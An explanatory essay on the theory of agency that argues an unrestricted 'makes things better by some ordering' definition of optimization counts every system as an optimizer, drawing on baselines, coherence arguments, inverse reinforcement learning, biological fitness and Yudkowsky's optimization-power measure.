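# Can optimization be defined as making things somewhat better without becoming a tautology?

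## What it means to call something an optimizer

In the theory of agency, an optimizer is something that pushes the world towards some outcomes rather than others. People are the standard example, and writers usually add natural selection and chess programs. It is surprisingly hard to say what these have in common. Dovetail, a research group working on the mathematical foundations of agency, reports in *Defining optimization* that no formal definition has yet gained acceptance, and that people tend to rely on recognizing an optimizer when they see one.

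The most natural definition, the weak definition, is that a system optimizes if it makes things better by some ordering, meaning some ranking of outcomes from worse to better. The trouble is that this definition counts even a burst pipe as an optimizer. Someone who mops a kitchen floor and leaves it clean and dry has optimized, because things are now better by the household's standards. If a pipe bursts the next day and floods the floor, things are worse by those standards. But the weak definition requires only some ordering, and there is certainly one that ranks flooded floors above dry ones, even if nobody alive holds it. The pipe has made things better by that ordering.

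The problem is worse if one may choose the ordering after looking at the floor, because one can then put whatever happened at the top. Every system that has any effect then passes the test (the next section gives the proof). This turns the claim that optimizers bring about high-utility futures, meaning futures that score high by the relevant standard, from an apparent discovery about the world into a tautology, a sentence that is true by the meaning of its words alone. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished working note on the theory of optimization, calls this the "degenerate representation objection": one can always describe some random thing as optimized for doing whatever it is doing.

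### Outcomes, orderings, utilities and baselines

An outcome is a state of affairs that a system may bring about, and the outcome space is the set of all outcomes. Suppose the kitchen floor can only end the evening clean, dirty, wet or flooded. The household ranks these four outcomes in that order, from best to worst.

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that rank higher. For this household, the numbers could be 10, 6, 3 and 0 or 10, 9, 8 and 0, since both sets put the four outcomes in the same order. The difference between the sets matters when chance is involved, as in a choice between a floor that is certain to be wet and a coin toss between clean and flooded. On the first set, the toss is worth 5 on average and the wet floor 3, so the toss is preferable. On the second, the toss is still worth 5, but the wet floor is worth 8. An ordering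 alone cannot settle such a choice, because it does not show how much better one outcome is than another.

"Better" is also a comparison with a baseline, which is what one takes to happen if the system is absent or acts at random. Suppose the floor was dirty at six o'clock, the pipe began to leak at seven, and someone with a mop fought the leak until nine, when the floor was wet. The floor is worse than it was at six, but better than it would have been without the mopper, when it would have flooded. Now suppose that random handling of the mop and the stopcock would have produced the four outcomes equally often. On the first set of numbers, that gives an average utility of 4.75, and the wet floor, at 3, falls below it. Whether anyone made things better therefore depends on the baseline, even though the events and the household's ordering are the same in all three comparisons. Formal work makes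 this dependence explicit. *Optimisation Measures* (2023), for example, treats the amount of optimization as a function of a utility function and two probability distributions over outcomes, one for the baseline and one for what happens with the system at work.

### Best, good enough, and better

People use the word "optimal" loosely in everyday speech. In the discussion of *There Is No Empirical Optimal* (2025), a post on a statistics blog, one contributor complains about students who call a model's fit "more optimal" or "less optimal", as if the word meant "better" and not "best". The complaint is fair, but there are several distinct achievements here that people confuse.

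*We Are Optimizers*, a philosophical paper, has a clean case for separating two of them. Moe is selling his house and has five offers, each 20% above the one before. He knows them all, the buyers will stand by their offers, waiting costs nothing, and Moe cares only about the price. Say the lowest offer is $100,000; then the fourth is $172,800 and the fifth $207,360. To maximize is to reach the best available outcome, so a maximizer takes the fifth. To satisfice is to reach an outcome that is good enough, and a seller who set out to get $150,000 can take the fourth offer and be content. (Whether that could be rational under such generous conditions is a matter of dispute. A popular objection is that the seller has better reasons to take the fifth.)

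Improving is a third concept, which only requires leaving matters better than the baseline. If Moe had been about to accept $100,000, switching to an offer of $120,000 would be an improvement, even though $120,000 is not the best offer available and would not be good enough for a seller who wants $150,000.

Write *u* for the utility function and *x* for the outcome that the system reaches. Then:

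- the system maximizes if *u*(*x*) ≥ *u*(*y*) for every available outcome *y*;
- it satisfices if *u*(*x*) ≥ *t*, where *t* is the threshold for good enough;
- it improves if *u*(*x*) > *u*(*b*), where *b* is the baseline.

Improving is less demanding than maximizing or satisficing. A maximizer improves on any baseline that leaves room for improvement, and a satisficer improves on any baseline below the threshold, but an improver may never get near the threshold or the maximum.

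A definition meant to cover evolution, people and search programs tends to end up requiring only improvement, because the other two options would exclude some of them. Natural selection retains variants that out-reproduce the variants around them. It does not produce the best possible organism, and it would not stop at any level of fitness. People seldom find the best of anything, and a chess program can win without proof that its moves were the best ones. Even people who optimize professionally settle for less than the maximum. Another contributor to the discussion of *There Is No Empirical Optimal* used to work in mixed integer programming, where some of the quantities to choose must be whole numbers, and recalls that a nearly optimal answer often came orders of magnitude faster than a proof of optimality.

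So defining optimization by the best would exclude nearly everything the definition was meant to cover, and defining it by good enough would require a threshold that evolution does not have. Comparing two candidates is much easier. An evolutionary algorithm, a search program modelled on natural selection, needs only a way to tell which of two candidates is better. "Better" therefore seems to be the one notion that fits the whole list, but it also fits the burst pipe unless something limits which ordering can define "better".

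### A published relative of the weak definition

Some people who work on optimization have defined it in a way quite close to this. An older version of the wiki page on optimization at LessWrong, a web forum on reasoning and AI, defines an optimization process as any process that systematically finds "solutions that are better than the solution used before". *Robust Constraint* quotes this wording as the forum's canonical notion and tentatively traces it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the AI theorist who wrote many of the forum's founding essays. A still earlier version of the page is even closer to the weak definition. It requires solutions to be "higher rather than lower relative to some ordering over outcomes" and doesn't restrict which ordering that is.

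Both wordings add conditions to the weak definition. Both contain the word "systematically", and the earliest adds that an entity prefers a state if it pushes reality there across many contexts and not just by accident. These conditions exclude flukes, but they do not obviously exclude pipes, since burst pipes regularly wet floors. Both versions also require the process to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. This condition is more promising, and it leads to Yudkowsky's measure of optimization in bits, which a later section discusses.

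The wiki's examples help explain why the looseness was easy to miss. One is natural selection, with "better replicators" as its implicit preference. Another is Deep Blue, the chess computer, which has a great deal of optimization power in chess and almost none elsewhere. In both cases the reader supplies the ordering without noticing, because everyone knows that chess players try to win, and biologists rank organisms by reproductive success. The current page, LessWrong's *Optimization*, was last edited by Yudkowsky in May 2026. It starts instead from what an observer can predict, which a later section discusses.

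More formal definitions have the same gap. Bagiński (2024), in *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame*, starts from a set of world states, a ranking of them, and a rule that takes each state to the next. Optimization then means that the rule reliably takes states to higher-ranked ones. Bagiński doubts that the idea is very useful in this form, because a ranking without anything like a utility function is quite limiting. Dovetail calls a system an optimizing system if its trajectory goes up "a given state ordering". (Flint, whom the next paragraphs introduce, uses the same term for something more specific, and the later sections follow his use.) The word "given" is important because in some settings nobody gives the ordering.

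### Problems that come with an objective, and things that do not

In mathematics, an optimization problem consists of a function *f* and a set of permitted values, and the task is to find the permitted *x* at which *f*(*x*) is greatest (or least, if *f* is a cost). The function is specified before anyone starts to solve the problem. *Efficiency Is the Enemy*, a chapter on optimization models and their troubles, borrows from Smith (1992) a list of four things that a modeller must specify: an actor, an objective function, a set of possible strategies, and the constraints that determine what the actor can achieve. Moe's house sale has all four. He is the actor, the price is the objective, his strategies are the offers he might accept, and the constraint is that nobody has offered more than $207,360. The chapter adds that many would-be optimizers fail to identify any of the four.

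Saying that something in the world optimizes is a different kind of claim. Flint (2020) opens *The Ground of Optimization* by asking what a computer program that solves an optimization problem has to do with a team of people building a house. The program has an objective because a programmer wrote one down, and the builders have drawings and a client. Nobody specified an objective for natural selection or for water flowing downhill. An observer can see where the water starts and where it ends up, but has to supply the objective.

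This changes what counts as failure. If a program returns a value below the maximum of *f*, it has failed, and redescribing the result can't change that because *f* was fixed beforehand. When the observer supplies the objective, they can always redescribe an apparent failure as success at something else. In the LessWrong discussion thread *Seq Rerun Aiming at the Target*, one commenter proposed that we would have evidence for water as an optimization process if we saw it avoid local minima (hollows partway down, where water normally collects) and steer itself to the lowest place on earth. Another asked who says that water has to optimize for the lowest place, since perhaps it optimizes for sitting in local minima, which it does very well. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Aiming at the Target* (2008) called stars optimization processes because they maximize the production of entropy. Whether or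 not the physics is right, calling a star an optimizer tells us little until we know what would have disqualified it.

### Three cases and three requirements

We can test each proposed definition on the same three cases: a rock that stays where it is in a box, a ball that rolls down the side of a valley and comes to rest at the bottom, and a chess program such as Stockfish that beats strong opponents.

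A definition is wrong if it counts the rock as an optimizer or leaves out the chess program. The ball is a less clear case, because people who have thought hard about it disagree. *Defining optimization* accepts that simple systems which settle into a resting state are optimizers, but treats them as boring and agents as the interesting case. *Robust Constraint* rejects any notion of optimization that includes a ball rolling downhill, unless there is a good theoretical reason for it or evidence that the notion is useful. So the verdict on the ball isn't enough to reject a definition, but a definition should give a verdict and some reason for it.

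A definition of optimization also has to exclude something. A definition is trivial if it applies to everything, or to everything that has any effect, and the weak definition seems trivial in this sense when the ordering can be chosen freely. A definition can meet this requirement and still allow degrees of optimization. In the LessWrong thread *What Separates an Optimizer From Something We Merely Describe as Optimizing?*, the person who asked the question came away thinking that it might not have a yes-or-no answer. That would be fine, as long as some things end up at or near the bottom of the scale.

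An observer must also be able to apply the definition without already knowing the answer. Suppose we say that a system optimizes if it moves the world up its own preference ordering. This excludes many things, including the burst pipe, which has no preferences. But to apply it to the ball, or to natural selection, we must first know whether the thing has a preference ordering and what is in it, which was more or less the original question. The definition is therefore circular. Dovetail points out that a formal definition might settle in principle whether a system optimizes and still leave us unable to tell in practice, and it looks for approximate methods to close that gap. Circularity is a worse defect than this practical difficulty, because a circular definition gives us nothing independent to approximate. We could remove the circularity by allowing any preference ordering, but the definition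 would become trivial again, and insisting on the system's real goal to avoid that would bring the circularity back.

Finally, the definition should support predictions. If you learn that a chess program optimizes for winning, you can predict before the game starts that it will probably win, even if you have no idea which moves it will play. But learning that a burst pipe optimized for exactly the flood it caused doesn't help you predict anything about the next pipe.

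## Why an unrestricted "better" counts every system

The burst pipe passes the weak definition because some ordering ranks flooded floors above dry ones. There is nothing special about pipes, as a short argument shows:

1. A system optimizes if it makes things better by some ordering.
2. Any ranking of the outcomes is an ordering, whether or not anyone holds it.
3. For every system that has an effect, there is a ranking by which that effect is an improvement.
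4. So every system that has an effect optimizes.

Step 1 is the weak definition, and step 2 states what "some ordering" allows. Step 3 is a mathematical claim and needs a proof. Anyone who accepts the proof but finds step 4 absurd has to restrict the orderings or give up the definition.

The burst pipe counts as an optimizer under the weak definition because the definition only requires that some suitable ordering exists. The ranking with flooded floors at the top existed, in whatever sense rankings exist, before the pipe burst. Looking at the floor just makes it easy to find. People usually complain about the timing, because someone looks at the futures a system produced and declares them good because the system produced them. That is how it happens in practice, but the timing isn't essential.

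### Without a baseline

For any system that brings about an outcome *x*, we can define a utility function *u* with *u*(*x*) = 1 and *u*(*y*) = 0 for every other outcome *y*. No outcome scores above 1, so the system has done as well as it could by this utility function. The proof uses no other fact about the system, so it applies to the rock in its box, the ball in the valley and the chess program.

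If we can choose any utility function, every system achieves the best outcome, not just a better one, so replacing "better" with "best" doesn't avoid the tautology. For example, a chess program that resigns on its first move maximizes the utility function that gives 1 to resigning on the first move and 0 to everything else.

Chance complicates this slightly. Suppose a system may leave the kitchen floor clean, dirty, wet or flooded, each with some probability. Once the evening is over, the proof applies to whatever state the floor is in. But expected utility, the average of *u* weighted by the probabilities, reaches its maximum only if every possible outcome has the top score, which here means giving all four the same score. Every system then does as well as possible, because no outcome is better than any other. We can exclude such utility functions by requiring an improvement on a baseline.

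### With a baseline

Write *p*₀(*x*) for the probability of outcome *x* on the baseline and *p*ₛ(*x*) for its probability with the system at work. The definition now requires expected utility to be higher under *p*ₛ than under *p*₀. Assume for the moment that *p*₀(*x*) is never zero, and set

*u*(*x*) = *p*ₛ(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*).

Outcomes that the system makes more likely score above 1, and outcomes that it makes less likely score below 1. On the baseline, expected utility is

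Σ *p*₀(*x*) · *p*ₛ(*x*)/*p*₀(*x*) = Σ *p*ₛ(*x*) = 1.

With the system at work it is Σ *p*ₛ(*x*)²/*p*₀(*x*), so the rise is

Σ *p*ₛ(*x*)²/*p*₀(*x*) − 1 = Σ (*p*ₛ(*x*) − *p*₀(*x*))² / *p*₀(*x*).

This follows from expanding the square on the right, since each set of probabilities adds up to 1. Statisticians call the right-hand side the chi-squared divergence of *p*ₛ from *p*₀. Each term is a square divided by a positive number, so the sum is never negative, and it is zero only if the two distributions agree on every outcome. A system that changes any of the probabilities therefore improves on the baseline according to this utility function. If the system can produce an outcome that had no chance on the baseline, a simpler utility function works. It assigns 1 to that outcome and 0 to all others, so expected utility rises from zero to a positive number.

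The calculation below is for someone with a mop who is moderately good at keeping the floor clean, assuming that using the mop and the stopcock at random would produce the four outcomes equally often.

| Outcome | Baseline *p*₀ | With the mopper *p*ₛ | *u* = *p*ₛ/*p*₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Dirty | 0.25 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Wet | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Flooded | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

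Expected utility is 1 under the baseline. With the mopper it is 0.64 + 0.36 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 1.2. The chi-squared divergence is (0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.0025 + 0.0225)/0.25 = 0.2, which equals the rise in expected utility.

The weak definition uses only an ordering of outcomes, and that is enough for this result. The mopper brings about the top outcome with probability 0.4 instead of 0.25, one of the top two with 0.7 instead of 0.5, and one of the top three with 0.9 instead of 0.75. Any numbers that respect the ranking therefore have a higher average with the mopper than without. For example, the household's own 10, 6, 3 and 0 average 4.75 on the baseline and 6.4 with the mopper. The same reasoning works for any system if we rank the outcomes by *p*ₛ/*p*₀.

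A leaking pipe could have the mopper's probabilities in reverse: 0.1 for clean, 0.2 for dirty, 0.3 for wet and 0.4 for flooded. The pipe's own ratios are 0.4, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.6, and if we use these as utilities, the pipe also raises expected utility from 1 to 1.2. By the household's numbers, the pipe lowers the average from 4.75 to 3.1. It still counts as making things better under the weak definition, because that definition lets us judge the mopper by one utility function and the pipe by another.

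If we judge the mopper by the pipe's utility function, expected utility falls from 1 to 0.8. In general, a system that makes things better by one utility function makes them worse by the same amount when that function is reversed. A mopper who counts as an optimizer under the weak definition therefore also counts as a saboteur under a parallel definition of sabotage.

The converse also holds. If *p*ₛ and *p*₀ are the same, expected utility is the same whatever *u* is, so the system fails the definition. With a baseline, then, the weak definition is equivalent to "makes a difference to the probabilities of the outcomes". This isn't strictly a tautology, since a rock in a box in the next room presumably makes no difference to the kitchen floor. But making a difference is not the same as optimizing. Whether the rock fails also depends on how we describe the outcomes. If they include what is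 in the box, the rock makes a difference by being there.

### Trivial, circular, or true by definition

People often confuse three complaints about this definition: that it is trivial, that it is circular, and that it turns claims about optimizers into tautologies.

The definition is certainly trivial. Without a baseline it applies to everything, and with a baseline it applies to everything that makes a difference.

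The definition isn't circular as it stands. Someone who knew the two sets of probabilities for an alien machine could calculate the ratios and apply the definition without knowing what the machine was for. The definition becomes circular only if we try to repair it by requiring improvement according to the system's own ordering.

Whether "optimizers bring about high-utility futures" is a tautology depends on which ordering defines utility. If it is the ordering that qualified the system as an optimizer, the sentence is true by definition, at least if "high" only means "higher than the baseline". If it is the household's ordering, the sentence is false, because the leaking pipe qualifies as an optimizer and tends to flood the kitchen. The danger is that someone will establish the sentence in the first sense, which is easy, and then use it in the second, where it would be worth knowing if it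 were true.

A statement can be true by definition without being defective. "Bachelors are unmarried" is true by definition, but learning that a particular man is a bachelor is still informative. If the definition of an optimizer excluded many things, learning that a particular system is an optimizer would be just as informative, and the tautology would be harmless. The most serious objection is therefore that the definition is trivial because it excludes too little.

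### Any behaviour maximizes something

Decision theorists have met the same problem. Coherence arguments are meant to show that an agent whose choices don't fit together is certain to lose out. Suppose someone prefers cherries to apples, bananas to cherries, and apples to bananas, and will pay a penny for each swap. Starting with an apple, they can pay three pennies and end up with an apple again. According to these arguments, an agent who wants to avoid such losses should choose as if maximizing the expected value of some utility function.

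Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected to the inference that a sufficiently competent agent must be pursuing goals. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* summarizes his argument in two premises: any behaviour maximizes some utility function, and not all behaviour is goal-directed. So a system's behaviour can maximize some utility function without being goal-directed. The comment accepts this as technically sound but argues that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals.

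The premise about behaviour applies the proof without a baseline to whole histories instead of outcomes. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* states that an agent with any history of behaviour could have a utility function that rates that history above all others. Even the fruit trader can be coherent in this sense. If the outcomes are histories, an apple at the start and an apple after three swaps belong to different outcomes, and the trader may like trading in a circle.

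We can also score a system step by step if it follows a fixed rule. Give it 1 point each time it takes the action that its rule prescribes after the history so far, and 0 points for any other action. The system then earns every available point. (If a run can end early, the system might score more by breaking the rule once to keep running. Awarding no points after the first breach prevents this.) AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* gives the example of a creature that just twitches around. The twitching maximizes a utility function that rewards exactly those twitches. The article also notes that others had made the underlying observation before Shah.

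Shah's argument is about an inference, so somebody who thinks that advanced agents will have goals can accept its premise and offer other reasons, for example that people will build them to have goals. Other reasons can't rescue the weak definition. If every system maximizes some utility function, "improves by some utility function" can't distinguish systems that optimize from those that don't. One could exclude utility functions that depend on whole histories, or orderings that take too long to describe, but the weak definition doesn't restrict what counts as an ordering.

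This problem causes practical difficulty in inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that tries to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour. It does this by looking for a reward function (roughly, a utility function that scores each step) that makes the observed behaviour optimal. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2000) begins by characterizing all the reward functions for which a given policy, or rule for choosing actions, is optimal. These always include the function that assigns zero reward to everything, under which every policy is optimal.

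The zero function and after-the-fact orderings are useless for slightly different reasons. The zero function fits all behaviour equally well, while an after-the-fact ordering fits one system's behaviour and can rank other systems' behaviour poorly. Requiring improvement over a baseline rules out the zero function, since a tie is not an improvement, but it doesn't rule out after-the-fact orderings such as *p*ₛ/*p*₀.

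Ng and Russell choose among the remaining candidates by adding a penalty that favours simple reward functions. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* explains that the penalty encourages rewards that are non-zero in only a few states, and that a heavier penalty gives a simpler reward function. The preference for simplicity is sensible, but it comes from the researchers rather than the behaviour, and more observation of the same kind would not make it unnecessary. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch credit Russell with observing in 1998 that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward. They show that one can recover the reward up to a constant by watching an agent pursue it in sufficiently different environments, provided the agent gets a bonus for keeping its choices somewhat random.

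All this work is about identifying what an agent is optimizing, on the assumption that it is optimizing something. The weak definition is supposed to determine whether a system is optimizing at all. Finding a reward function that fits the system's behavior can't determine this, because some reward function always fits.

### Survival of the fittest

Biologists have faced a similar charge since the nineteenth century. Herbert Spencer summed up natural selection as the survival of the fittest, and critics asked what "fittest" meant. If the fittest organisms are by definition those that reproduce most, then the principle means only that the organisms that reproduce most reproduce most. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* points out that biologists have often made the problem worse by defining fitness this way. In 1968, for example, C. H. Waddington described the fittest individuals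 as those "most effective in leaving gametes to the next generation". Pence and Ramsey describe the difficulty as one of explanation, because fitness can't cause actual evolutionary outcomes if we define it by those outcomes.

The flood example has the same problem. If our only reason for assigning the pipe an ordering that favors floods is that the floor flooded, then "the floor flooded because the pipe was optimizing for floods" means only that the floor flooded.

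The best-known reply is Mills and Beatty's *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), and Robert Brandon proposed something similar at about the same time. They define fitness as a propensity, a disposition to leave offspring with certain probabilities. An organism can therefore be fit without ever reproducing, just as a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. If a hawk kills one of two identical birds in the same wood before it breeds, and the other bird does breed, then the survivor was fitter if fitness means actual reproduction, but the two were equally fit if fitness is a propensity. On the propensity definition, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring is no longer a tautology, because a fitter organism can be unlucky and leave fewer.

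Philosophers disagree about how much this achieves. *Fitness as a Function* objects that even if the principle is no longer true by definition, a propensity to dissolve hardly explains why something dissolves, and at best points towards an explanation. That seems right, but sugar's propensity to dissolve is informative when we can say what about sugar gives it that propensity. A biologist can often do the same for fitness by pointing to a thicker coat or a longer beak.

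A more technical worry is that it is hard to say which propensity fitness is. If one line has two offspring per organism every year and another alternates between one and three, both average two. But over any two years the first line multiplies by four and the second only by three. Defining fitness as average offspring would make the two lines equally fit, so the definition needs a correction for variance. Other cases need further corrections, so Brandon's general formula contains a function whose form one can specify only after examining the particular case. The Encyclopedia argues that there may be no end to such corrections, and that if so, the propensity definition will not remove the threat of triviality.

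A blank that we fill in after looking at the case should sound familiar. It is less of a scandal in biology, though, because Pence and Ramsey have a proposal for filling it in advance. They define fitness by the long-run growth rate of an organism's possible lines of descent, averaged over how probable each line is. For the steady organism this is 2 per generation, and for the alternating one it is the square root of 3, or about 1.73. The right organism comes out ahead without a special correction. (The definition has conditions of its own, since the long-run rate doesn't settle down in every population.)

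The same reply does not rescue the weak definition. Even if we say that a system optimizes when it has a propensity to make things better, so that an optimizer can be unlucky, every system that makes a difference still passes. The proof with a baseline already relies on the probabilities *p*ₛ rather than on what actually happened. Propensities help in biology because the standard is fixed. Biologists disagree about how to count descendants, and over what period, but they can't say that a lineage that died out was fit for dying out. The weak definition lets us choose the standard in that way, which puts it in a worse position than the survival of the fittest.

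### Does everything optimize a little?

A bolder response is to accept that everything may optimize, and that the interesting question is how much. A commenter on Yudkowsky's *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) responds this way.

The post itself is about what we predict when we call someone a good chess player. Yudkowsky can't predict the moves of Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, or those of a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". His belief that Kasparov is better still has content, because it predicts that the game will end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. A huge number of possible positions would prove it wrong. This works because the rules of chess define which positions are wins before the game starts.

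In the comments, someone asked for an example of a phenomenon that is not an optimization, and was told that this is like asking for something without a weight. A pebble hardly optimizes anything, animals do somewhat better, and humans better still. If we pick a system and a goal at random, the score will probably be close to zero, and about half the time it will be negative, which means the system is optimizing slightly for the opposite goal. To optimize for nothing at all, a system would have to score exactly zero on every goal. Another commenter answered that some things in our universe have no mass, and that many things can score zero on a scale.

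The first commenter is almost entirely right on this point. A system scores zero on every goal only if *p*ₛ equals *p*₀, and exact equality is rare if we describe the outcomes finely enough. But the comparison to weight is flawed because a pebble has one weight and a separate score for each goal, so we can't say how much it optimizes without specifying the goal.

If we give each system the goal that suits it best, we measure how far it shifts the probabilities, whatever the direction. The chi-squared divergence looks like a natural score for this, since it is the rise in expected utility when *u* is *p*ₛ/*p*₀. The mopper and the leaking pipe both score 0.2, and a burst pipe that floods the floor with certainty scores 3. If wins, draws and losses are equally likely on the baseline, a chess program that always wins scores 2, and so does one that always loses. The size of the shift is worth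 measuring, but it isn't skill at chess. Dovetail's *Defining optimization* gives the good example of a bottle cap, which makes an enormous difference to where the water can go, though hardly anyone would call it an optimizer.

Degrees become useful once we fix the goal. By the household's numbers, the mopper raises the average by 1.65 and the leaking pipe lowers it by 1.65, which is the distinction we wanted. But we can draw that distinction because we fixed the goal, and the degrees only refine it by adding how much each one helps or harms.

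Other participants in the thread resisted the idea that everything optimizes. One said that if gravity and expanding gases count, then everything seems to, which "isn't very useful". The original example was a pinball, which ends up in the hole whatever route it takes, and this seems to make gravity a very good optimizer. Someone replied that if gravity has a goal, it is presumably to bring all objects down, and it fails at this nearly all the time. The machine's designer, on the other hand, wants games of a certain length that keep players coming back. Someone else described pinball machines as processes for moving quarters in through a slot and out through a locked door. People can keep proposing goals like these indefinitely, which is the problem with leaving "better" unrestricted.

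Commenters also disagreed about entropy, which is (very roughly) a measure of how many microscopic arrangements would look the same to us. One argued that nature optimizes by maximizing entropy. Another replied that rising entropy moves things towards a wide target, not a narrow one, so predicting it only means being almost certain that the system will end up in a class that includes almost every state. The reply is correct if the baseline is a random draw from all states, because the class was already that probable. But if the baseline is a gas that stays in one half of its container, letting the gas expand changes the probabilities a great deal. So a baseline can exclude some implausible candidates, as long as it is fixed.

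### How serious is the objection?

Dovetail discusses this objection under "trivial optimization targets". Given any trajectory of a system, one could argue that the system was optimizing for the exact outcome it reached, just as one can find a utility function to fit any sequence of choices. The group doesn't consider this a serious challenge to definitions of optimization, but thinks a good definition has to clarify the matter.

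Dovetail is understandably relaxed about this. Its definition requires the system's trajectory to go up a given ordering, and the proofs don't apply if the ordering really is given. They show that each system improves things by some ordering, but they don't settle whether a particular system improves things by a particular ordering. The leaking pipe, for example, still doesn't go up the household's ordering.

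Nobody has given us an ordering for natural selection or a pipe, and if the definition lets us supply whichever one fits, every system counts as an optimizer again. So a definition needs a rule about which orderings we may use, and that rule will decide most of the cases we care about. The objection defeats the weak definition, which has no such rule, but it doesn't undermine the idea that some things optimize and others don't.

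*Robust Constraint* mostly stops talking about optimization and says instead that certain conditions constrain a system to stay within some region of its possible states. Its author thinks this partly evades the objection, since "constraint" does not suggest a purpose. It does sound more natural to say that a bottle cap constrains the position of the water than that it optimizes it, but that is because the claim is weaker. To explain what a chess program has that a bottle cap lacks, we still have to say what makes some of those regions targets.

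## Fixing the ordering and the comparison beforehand

The obvious repair is to make people name the ordering before they see the outcome. Someone who has already said that dry floors are better than flooded ones can't then claim that a pipe improved the floor by flooding it. But moving a mop at random will sometimes leave a floor clean, so a good result by an ordering named in advance may still be luck. The repair therefore usually also involves asking how unlikely such a good result was.

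Yudkowsky suggested a way to measure this in a LessWrong post of September 2008, and went into more detail a month later in *Measuring Optimization Power*. He collects all the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the system reached and asks what share of the outcome space they take up. A small share means a small target. Since the shares are often astronomically small, he converts them to bits by taking a logarithm. With *p*₀ for the baseline probabilities, as before, the optimization power of reaching *x* is

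OP(*x*) = −log₂ Σ *p*₀(*y*),

where the sum covers every outcome *y* that ranks at least as high as *x*. Each time the target halves, the score goes up by one bit, so 20 bits means hitting a target of about one in a million.

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a post that reviews several proposals of this kind, gives an example in which a system reaches the second best of eight equally weighted outcomes. Two of the eight outcomes, or a quarter, are at least that good, so the score is 2 bits. The best outcome would score 3 bits, and the worst would score 0 because all eight outcomes are at least that good.

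If the kitchen's four outcomes are equally likely and ranked by the household's ordering, a clean floor scores 2 bits, a dirty one 1, a wet one about 0.42 and a flooded one 0. The mopper from the previous section averages 1.18 bits and the leaking pipe 0.52. Random handling averages 0.85, so a score above zero doesn't by itself show skill. But the measure puts the mopper above this random baseline and the pipe below it, which the weak definition could not do.

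### What naming the ordering first achieves

Suppose you flip a fair coin 30 times and then choose an ordering that puts the string of heads and tails you got alone at the top. Your string scores 30 bits, but so would any of the other billion or so possible strings if you had chosen the ordering to suit it. A high score on an ordering chosen this way only shows that there were many possible outcomes.

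If the ordering comes first, the score has a useful guarantee. When nothing but the baseline is at work, the probability of scoring *k* bits or more is at most 2⁻ᵏ, because the outcome has to land in a top slice of the ordering whose total probability is no more than that. A score of 20 bits would then be a coincidence of one in a million. If an observer may choose among a thousand orderings after looking, the chance that at least one of them gives 20 bits could be as high as one in a thousand. With an unlimited choice there is no guarantee left. (The next section discusses charging for an ordering's description, which limits the choice in a more systematic way.)

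Yudkowsky says that highly optimized events are strong evidence for optimization processes that produce them. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* objected that this resembles a well-known mistake about *p*-values, which measure how surprising a result would be if only chance were at work. If we know that any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces a result that good only once in 1,024 attempts. The objection is right, because inferring an optimizer also requires knowing how probable the result would be if one were present. The score is therefore limited as evidence of where an outcome came from, but it is still a good measure of how high the outcome ranks in the ordering.

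### The weights matter as much as the ordering

Even with the ordering fixed, the score depends on how probability is spread over the outcomes. If the top two of the eight outcomes together have half the probability, the second best earns 1 bit instead of the 2 it would earn if all eight were equally likely. The spread matters even more on a continuum. As *Draft introduction to optimization* (2023) points out, if the states are the numbers from 0 to 1 and the probability is spread evenly, each exact number has probability zero, but the range of numbers at least as good does not, so the scores are finite. (The very best number is an exception, since the range shrinks to a point.) A different spread would change the scores.

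If we avoid the problem by counting every outcome once, the score depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. If the household divides "flooded" into five depths, there are eight outcomes instead of four, and a clean floor scores 3 bits instead of 2 for the same mopping. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher who worked on the measure in 2012, gives the example of an agent that has to print a whole number and wants it to be as small as possible. It prints 0. If the printer can handle ten digits, that scores about 33 bits, and if it can handle twenty, about 66, although the task is no harder.

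Counting outcomes also brings back the problem of choosing the ordering after the fact. In the discussion of Armstrong's *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), someone asked whether we could score a system on all possible goals and pick the goal with the highest score. The same person pointed out that every system's goal would then turn out to be making sure that the laws of physics hold, and every system would succeed perfectly. A commenter on *Towards Measures of Optimisation* explained that if we list one outcome in which the laws of physics hold and a huge number in which something breaks them, anything that prefers the first outcome counts as a very strong optimizer. Weighting each outcome by how likely it was anyway fixes this. The laws of physics were going to hold with probability 1, so no system gets any bits for that outcome.

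The score also doesn't account for effort. One complaint about *Towards Measures of Optimisation* was that pressing a button that produces the best of all possible worlds scores far more bits than pressing the button beside it, which produces a taco, though the two are equally easy to press. A commenter on Armstrong's post compared a program that does subtraction with one that solves hard logical puzzles. If we arrange the problems so that a random guess is equally likely to solve either, the programs get the same score. Yudkowsky uses a separate notion for this, intelligence, which he calls efficient optimization, and he suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used. Keeping the two notions separate seems reasonable, as long as nobody reads the number of bits as a measure of how clever the system is.

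### Whose ordering?

Yudkowsky's definition uses the process's own "implicit or explicit" preference ordering. For a chess program, we can point to the rules of chess and the programmer's intentions. We have nothing comparable for natural selection or a pipe, so the definition risks becoming circular.

Yudkowsky asks how we know that the string of 30 coin flips didn't come from a mind that wanted that very string, and answers that we should suppose such a mind only if doing so improves our predictions enough to justify the assumption (a later section takes this up). In a comment on the September post, the economist Robin Hanson raised the problem that any behaviour fits some preferences, and found it interesting that this causes so little trouble in practice. Yudkowsky replied that most things we call optimizers keep the same preferences for longer than the time between our observations,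 and that things of the same kind often have similar preferences.

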